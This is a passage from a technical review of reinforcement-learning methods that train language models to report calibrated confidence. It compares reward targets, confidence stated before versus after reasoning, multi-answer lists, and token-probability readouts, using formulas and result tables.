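$$c^* = \lambda\mu + (1-\lambda)\,p(x), \qquad \lambda = \gamma + \frac{1-\gamma}{G}.$$

The table applies both formulas to a question that the model gets right 62.5% of the time, using groups of eight. It reports the variance relative to that of the response's own outcome.

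| Target | Variance | Best number for a response with a 90% chance | Best number for a response with a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own outcome | 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Equal mix | 0.34 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| Group's success rate | 0.125 | 0.66 | 0.57 |

When the target is the group's success rate, the model gains little by reporting more confidence in a sound solution than in a shaky one to the same question. The equal mix keeps a little over half of that difference in confidence. Wang and colleagues prove that their mixed target leaves the best report unchanged under any strictly proper scoring rule, but the proof covers only reports that depend on the question alone. When the report can also depend on the model's own solution, the mix pulls the best report towards the average success rate for the question.

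DCPO's confidence reward uses the absolute distance between the stated confidence and the target, which a model minimizes by stating the target's median, not its mean. If the target is an equal mix of the response's own outcome and the success rate, and that rate is 0.625, the model does best to state about 0.81 when the answer is more likely right than wrong, and about 0.31 otherwise. If the target is the outcome alone, the best reports are 1 and 0. Using the success rate alone avoids this problem because its median is close to its mean.

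Ma and colleagues found the lowest average ECE with the mixed target, at 0.128, compared with 0.138 for the response's own outcome and 0.209 for the success rate. They used absolute distance, which is not a proper scoring rule, so these figures do not show how the targets would compare under a proper one.

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison because it used squared error throughout and trained every version on the same problems with the same algorithm. It used two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, and 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. All three versions in the table state their confidence after the answer. The first figure is ECE and the second is AUROC.

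| Target | Mathematics, 7B | Mathematics, 30B | TriviaQA, 7B | TriviaQA, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own outcome (RLCR) | 0.092 / 0.753 | 0.029 / 0.807 | 0.161 / 0.814 | 0.144 / 0.808 |
| Group's success rate | 0.079 / 0.793 | 0.039 / 0.787 | 0.121 / 0.840 | 0.183 / 0.868 |
| Equal mix | 0.059 / 0.780 | 0.027 / 0.811 | 0.141 / 0.789 | 0.119 / 0.839 |

The success rate has the highest AUROC in three of the four columns, although in theory it should weaken discrimination. The theory concerns different answers to the same question, while this AUROC pools answers to many questions. A model that recognizes hard questions can score well on the pooled measure even if it cannot tell its good answers to a question from its bad ones. That loss would affect someone choosing among several answers to one question, but these tests do not measure it.

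### Before or after the reasoning

If a model states its confidence before it starts to reason, the number can reflect only the question. The best report is then $p(x)$, the chance that an attempt will succeed. A system could use this number to send a hard question to a larger model before the first model starts working on it.

Li and colleagues proposed CoCA (co-optimized confidence and answers) in 2026. As Finlay and colleagues describe it, the model states its confidence before answering, and training compares that number with the group's success rate. CoCA rewards the confidence tokens and the answer tokens separately, as DCPO does.

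Finlay and colleagues tested a simplified version with one reward for the whole response, equal to correctness minus the squared distance between the stated confidence and the group's success rate. The 30-billion-parameter model reached an ECE of 0.023 in mathematics, among the lowest in the study, but its AUROC was 0.508. Its Brier score was 0.143, almost the same as the 0.142 it would have scored by stating its overall success rate, 82.8%, for every problem. The model had apparently learned only its average success rate.

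This collapse is probably not inherent in asking first. The 7-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of 0.681 with the same simplified reward.

One likely cause is the way GRPO combines rewards. All responses to a question share one success rate, so if the model states nearly the same confidence each time, the confidence reward hardly varies within the group. Correctness varies much more, so it dominates the advantage. Finlay and colleagues ran into this problem while developing their own method. The early confidence scores settled on a handful of values and never became more varied again.

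That method, CALIBER, asks for two numbers, $c_{\text{pre}}$ before the reasoning and $c_{\text{post}}$ after the answer. With $\hat p(x)$ for the group's success rate and $z$ for the response's own outcome, the reward for a well-formed response is

$$R = z + 1 + \bigl[1 - (c_{\text{pre}} - \hat p(x))^2\bigr] + \bigl[1 - (c_{\text{post}} - z)^2\bigr],$$

where the separate 1 is for following the format. To prevent the collapse, training starts with a stage that rewards only the early number and the format. It takes 400 of the 500 training steps for the smaller model and 100 for the larger one.

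For the smaller model, the number after the answer had an ECE of 0.028 and an AUROC of 0.806 in mathematics, compared with 0.092 and 0.753 under RLCR. Accuracy was 78.0%, compared with 78.6% under RLCR. The larger model's ECE fell less, from 0.029 to 0.022, and its AUROC was slightly lower than RLCR's. The researchers used results on these same mathematics problems to choose which checkpoint of each model to report, which makes every method in the comparison look better than it is.

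The results on other questions do not have that weakness. On TriviaQA, ECE was 0.082 for the smaller model and 0.111 for the larger one, compared with 0.161 and 0.144 under RLCR. On SimpleQA, where the smaller model got only 5% right, its ECE fell from 0.546 to 0.296. That is a large improvement, but the model's stated confidence was still far above its accuracy.

The model revised its first number in light of its solution. Outside mathematics, the smaller model's second number was on average 5.0 percentage points higher than its first when the answer was right and 3.6 points lower when it was wrong. These revisions go in the right direction but are small, so most of the information in the second number was already in the first.

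Finlay and colleagues argue that each number needs the target that matches its position. They tested this by swapping the two targets. On TriviaQA, the swap raised expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.082 to 0.128 for the smaller model and from 0.111 to 0.256 for the larger one. In mathematics, the swap slightly lowered ECE for the smaller model.

In theory, swapping the targets should matter only for the confidence reported after the answer. Before the reasoning, a response's own outcome and the group's success rate have the same expected value, $p(x)$, so squared error favours the same report with either target, though the success rate is less noisy. After the answer, the two targets favour different reports. The researchers measured calibration only on the later number, so the test mainly shows that this number is better trained on the response's own outcome. The swapped version also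 had a different first stage, with a correctness reward, which may explain part of the difference.

### Confidence in the reasoning

A correct answer can follow from faulty reasoning, so one might ask a model how sure it is of each. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, have the model state an answer confidence $c_a$ and a reasoning confidence $c_r$. Their reward is RLCR's, minus a penalty:

$$R = z - (z - c_a)^2 - \begin{cases} \lambda_{\text{pos}}\,(c_a - c_r)^2 & \text{if the answer is right,} \\ \lambda_{\text{neg}}\,c_r^2 & \text{if it is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

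After a right answer, the penalty discourages a gap between the two numbers. After a wrong one, it discourages confidence in the reasoning.

No part of this reward checks the reasoning itself, so nothing ties $c_r$ to the chance that the reasoning is sound. The numbers that earn the most can be found by setting the slopes of the expected reward to zero. If both weights equal $\lambda$ and the answer has probability $p$ of being right, they are

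$$c_a = \frac{p}{1 + \lambda p(1-p)}, \qquad c_r = p\,c_a.$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $p = 0.6$, the best answer confidence is 0.54 and the best reasoning confidence is 0.32. The best answer confidence is below the true probability unless $p$ is 0 or 1. RL-ARC therefore lacks the guarantee of a proper scoring rule and rewards mild underconfidence. This may still improve calibration for a model that starts out overconfident and never quite reaches the best answer confidence.

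The models were trained on mathematics problems with GRPO. The table gives averages over six mathematics tests and six tests of other reasoning and factual questions.

| Model and tests | Reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | RLCR | 54.8% | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, other questions | RLCR | 46.0% | 0.20 | 0.54 |
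| Qwen2.5-7B, other questions | RL-ARC | 47.3% | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | RLCR | 66.0% | 0.16 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.15 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-8B, other questions | RLCR | 51.0% | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B, other questions | RL-ARC | 51.6% | 0.17 | 0.69 |

For Qwen2.5-7B on other questions, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise, as one would expect if the model simply stated lower numbers. Its Brier score there was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 0.47 would have scored. The Qwen3-8B results support the method better because AUROC rose on both sets of tests, and lowering the numbers without changing their order could not have caused that.

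Lee and Lee also tested each half of the penalty separately on Qwen2.5-7B. ECE on other questions was 0.20 for RLCR, 0.15 with only the penalty after wrong answers, and 0.21 with only the penalty after right ones. With only the penalty after wrong answers, a model maximizes its reward by always stating a reasoning confidence of 0, which carries no information. The gain in calibration therefore seems to come more from discouraging high numbers than from any information in the model's stated confidence in its reasoning.

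### Several answers with a probability each

A single confidence gives no hint of what else the answer might be. A doctor who reads "tuberculosis, 0.4" would also want to know what makes up the other 0.6. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, train a model to list $K$ different answers in one response, with a confidence for each. If $z_i$ is 1 when answer $i$ is among the accepted answers and $q_i$ is its stated confidence, the reward is

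$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{K} z_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(q_i - z_i)^2.$$

With $K = 1$ this is RLCR's reward. Each confidence affects only its own squared term, so the expected reward is highest when each confidence equals the probability that its own answer is acceptable. The model also maximizes its expected reward by listing the $K$ answers most likely to be accepted. Because the second sum is an average and the first is not, an error in one confidence lowers the reward by only a third as much as under RLCR when $K = 3$.

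The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers per problem on three kinds of task. DDXPlus describes a patient's symptoms and accepts several plausible diagnoses. HotpotQA questions each have one right answer, but the version used here leaves out one or both of the necessary paragraphs, so the model often can't determine it. MBPP consists of short programming tasks, each of which many different programs can solve.

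The comparison is three separate responses sampled from a model trained with ordinary RLCR. The table gives the number of distinct correct answers among the three, then the accuracy and ECE of one main answer.

| Task | Training | Right answers among three | Accuracy of the main answer | ECE of the main answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus | One answer | 0.65 | 55% | 0.02 |
| DDXPlus | Three answers | 0.77 | 43% | 0.01 |
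| HotpotQA, incomplete | One answer | 0.22 | 17% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA, incomplete | Three answers | 0.27 | 19% | 0.31 |
| MBPP | One answer | 0.89 | 27% | 0.53 |
| MBPP | Three answers | 1.38 | 48% | 0.37 |

Listing answers produced more correct ones on every task and used less than half as many tokens as three separate responses. On DDXPlus, however, the first diagnosis was correct 12 percentage points less often. A reader who wants a single best answer on that task would be better off with the model trained to give one.

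Calibration became much worse on the incomplete HotpotQA questions. Puri and colleagues found that the model tended to make its three confidences add up to 1, as if the right answer had to be on the list, though it was there only about 27% of the time. The reward favours a smaller total in such cases, but the model did not learn this during training. Similarly, the models Wang and colleagues studied seldom tried low numbers.

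The model also makes its numbers add up to 1 in a medical example in the paper, where it assigns 0.40 to tuberculosis and 0.30 each to pneumonia and bronchitis. They don't need to add up to 1, because DDXPlus can accept all three diagnoses at once. The reward compares each diagnosis with a list of plausible ones, so 0.40 is the model's estimate of the chance that tuberculosis is on that list, not the chance that the patient has it.

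### The chance of being right or the model's own certainty

All the targets so far depend on whether answers are right. Stated confidence can also be judged by whether it is faithful, meaning that it matches the model's own certainty. That certainty is measured by something other than the stated number, such as how often the model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly.

A stated confidence can faithfully reflect how consistently a model gives an answer and still be poorly calibrated. Suppose a model has absorbed a common misconception and names Sydney as the capital of Australia in 19 of 20 runs. A stated confidence of 0.95 is faithful because it matches how often the model gives that answer. Now suppose the model answers 100 questions with the same consistency, and only 60 of the answers are right. Stating 0.95 for all of them is still faithful, but it gives an ECE of 0.35. The model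 would be perfectly calibrated if it stated 0.6 for each answer, but that would understate its consistency.

A reward can train the stated confidence to match either the agreement among a model's responses or their success rate. If all eight responses in a group wrongly name Sydney, the agreement is 1 and the success rate is 0. Training on agreement would raise the stated confidence towards 1, and would need no answer key. Training with a Brier term would lower it, though not necessarily to 0. If the model cannot distinguish this answer from the others it repeats as consistently, and 60% of all such answers are correct, its best report is 0.6. It can learn to state 0.6 and still name Sydney every time, because it has learned how often such answers are correct without learning that this one is wrong.

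The difference can be large. When Bani-Harouni and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, agreement among samples had about five times the ECE of the confidence they trained on outcomes, so a number that matched that agreement perfectly would have been much less well calibrated. Xu and colleagues first used supervised training to teach a model to report something close to a faithful number, and scoring its confidence against outcomes afterwards improved discrimination.

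Calibration is therefore the more useful standard for deciding whether to accept an answer. Faithfulness lets a user know whether asking again would probably produce a different answer, and it lets a researcher learn about the model's certainty without sampling it repeatedly.

### Written numbers or a direct readout

Fan and colleagues question whether a model should write its confidence as a number at all. They attribute two costs to doing so.

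The first comes from sampling. If the model can write different numbers after the same text, with average $\bar c$ and variance $v$, the expected squared distance from a target $t$ is

$$(\bar c - t)^2 + v.$$

Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right and the model states 0.6 or 0.8 equally often. The stated numbers average 0.7, but the expected Brier score is 0.01 worse than if it always stated 0.7 (0.22 instead of 0.21). The model can avoid this increase by always writing the same number after the same text. Fan and colleagues found that trained models used only a few numbers overall, so right and wrong answers often received the same one.

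The second drawback is that a written number is a discrete choice, so training can only sample a number, score it, and make it more or less likely. It can't directly calculate that 0.8 should have been slightly lower.

Their alternative, CREDO (short for confidence readout), adds two special tokens to the vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low. The model still writes its answer and an analysis of its uncertainty. At the point where the number would come, the system reads the probabilities $\pi(H)$ and $\pi(L)$ of the two tokens and computes

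$$c = \frac{\pi(H)}{\pi(H) + \pi(L)}.$$

This value can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and is computed without sampling. It is also a smooth function of the model's parameters, so training can reduce the squared error $(c - t)^2$ directly, as in ordinary supervised learning. The target $t$ is the mean of the response's own outcome and the group's success rate, so even a perfectly trained readout would be biased towards the question's average success rate.

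The direct route also eases the exploration problem. The model that almost always wrote 0.95 for an answer with a 30% chance of being right had a slope of only about 0.004 towards stating 0.3. With a readout of 0.95 and an average target of 0.3, the slope with respect to the difference between the two tokens' internal scores is $2 \times 0.65 \times 0.95 \times 0.05 \approx 0.06$. This slope still shrinks as the readout approaches 1, but the model can learn to report low numbers without having to try them first.

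CREDO also uses the readout to improve accuracy. It gives more weight to responses whose outcome differs most from the readout, such as confident mistakes and unexpected successes. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on mathematics, with one training run per method.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR, written number | 68.2% | 0.167 | 0.837 |
| RLCR, average over possible digits | 68.2% | 0.164 | 0.855 |
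| DCPO, written number | 71.5% | 0.222 | 0.846 |
| Two-token readout, trained only by reward | 69.5% | 0.262 | 0.869 |
| Correctness-only model with a separate predictor | 70.2% | 0.106 | 0.902 |
| CREDO | 75.3% | 0.094 | 0.933 |

The second row lets us test how much sampling noise contributes to RLCR's disadvantage. Fan and colleagues replaced the number the trained RLCR model wrote with the average implied by its digit probabilities. AUROC improved a little and ECE hardly changed, so sampling noise accounts for only a small part of the disadvantage.

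The training method matters more. A model with the two-token readout that learned only from rewards had a higher ECE than RLCR. The separate predictor, trained directly on correctness and attached to a model that never learned to state confidence, came close to CREDO's calibration in mathematics. It fell further behind on programming tasks, with an ECE of 0.125 against CREDO's 0.052. Direct training explains much of the gain in calibration, and the reward-based part of CREDO seems to contribute more to accuracy.

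CREDO gives users who set a confidence threshold finer control than RLCR does. In mathematics, CREDO's confidence took 372 different values across the test answers, compared with 15 for RLCR. A developer who wants a system to answer 80% of questions can therefore choose a cutoff that yields very close to that share. Over three training runs, the 80% of answers with the highest confidence were right 96.2% of the time with CREDO and 91.0% with RLCR, though part of that difference reflects CREDO's higher overall accuracy.

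Readers can see this probability only if whoever runs the model computes the readout and displays it. The response itself contains just the high or the low token, so its text doesn't show whether the probability was 0.55 or 0.99. By contrast, people can get a written number from any model by asking for it in an ordinary prompt.
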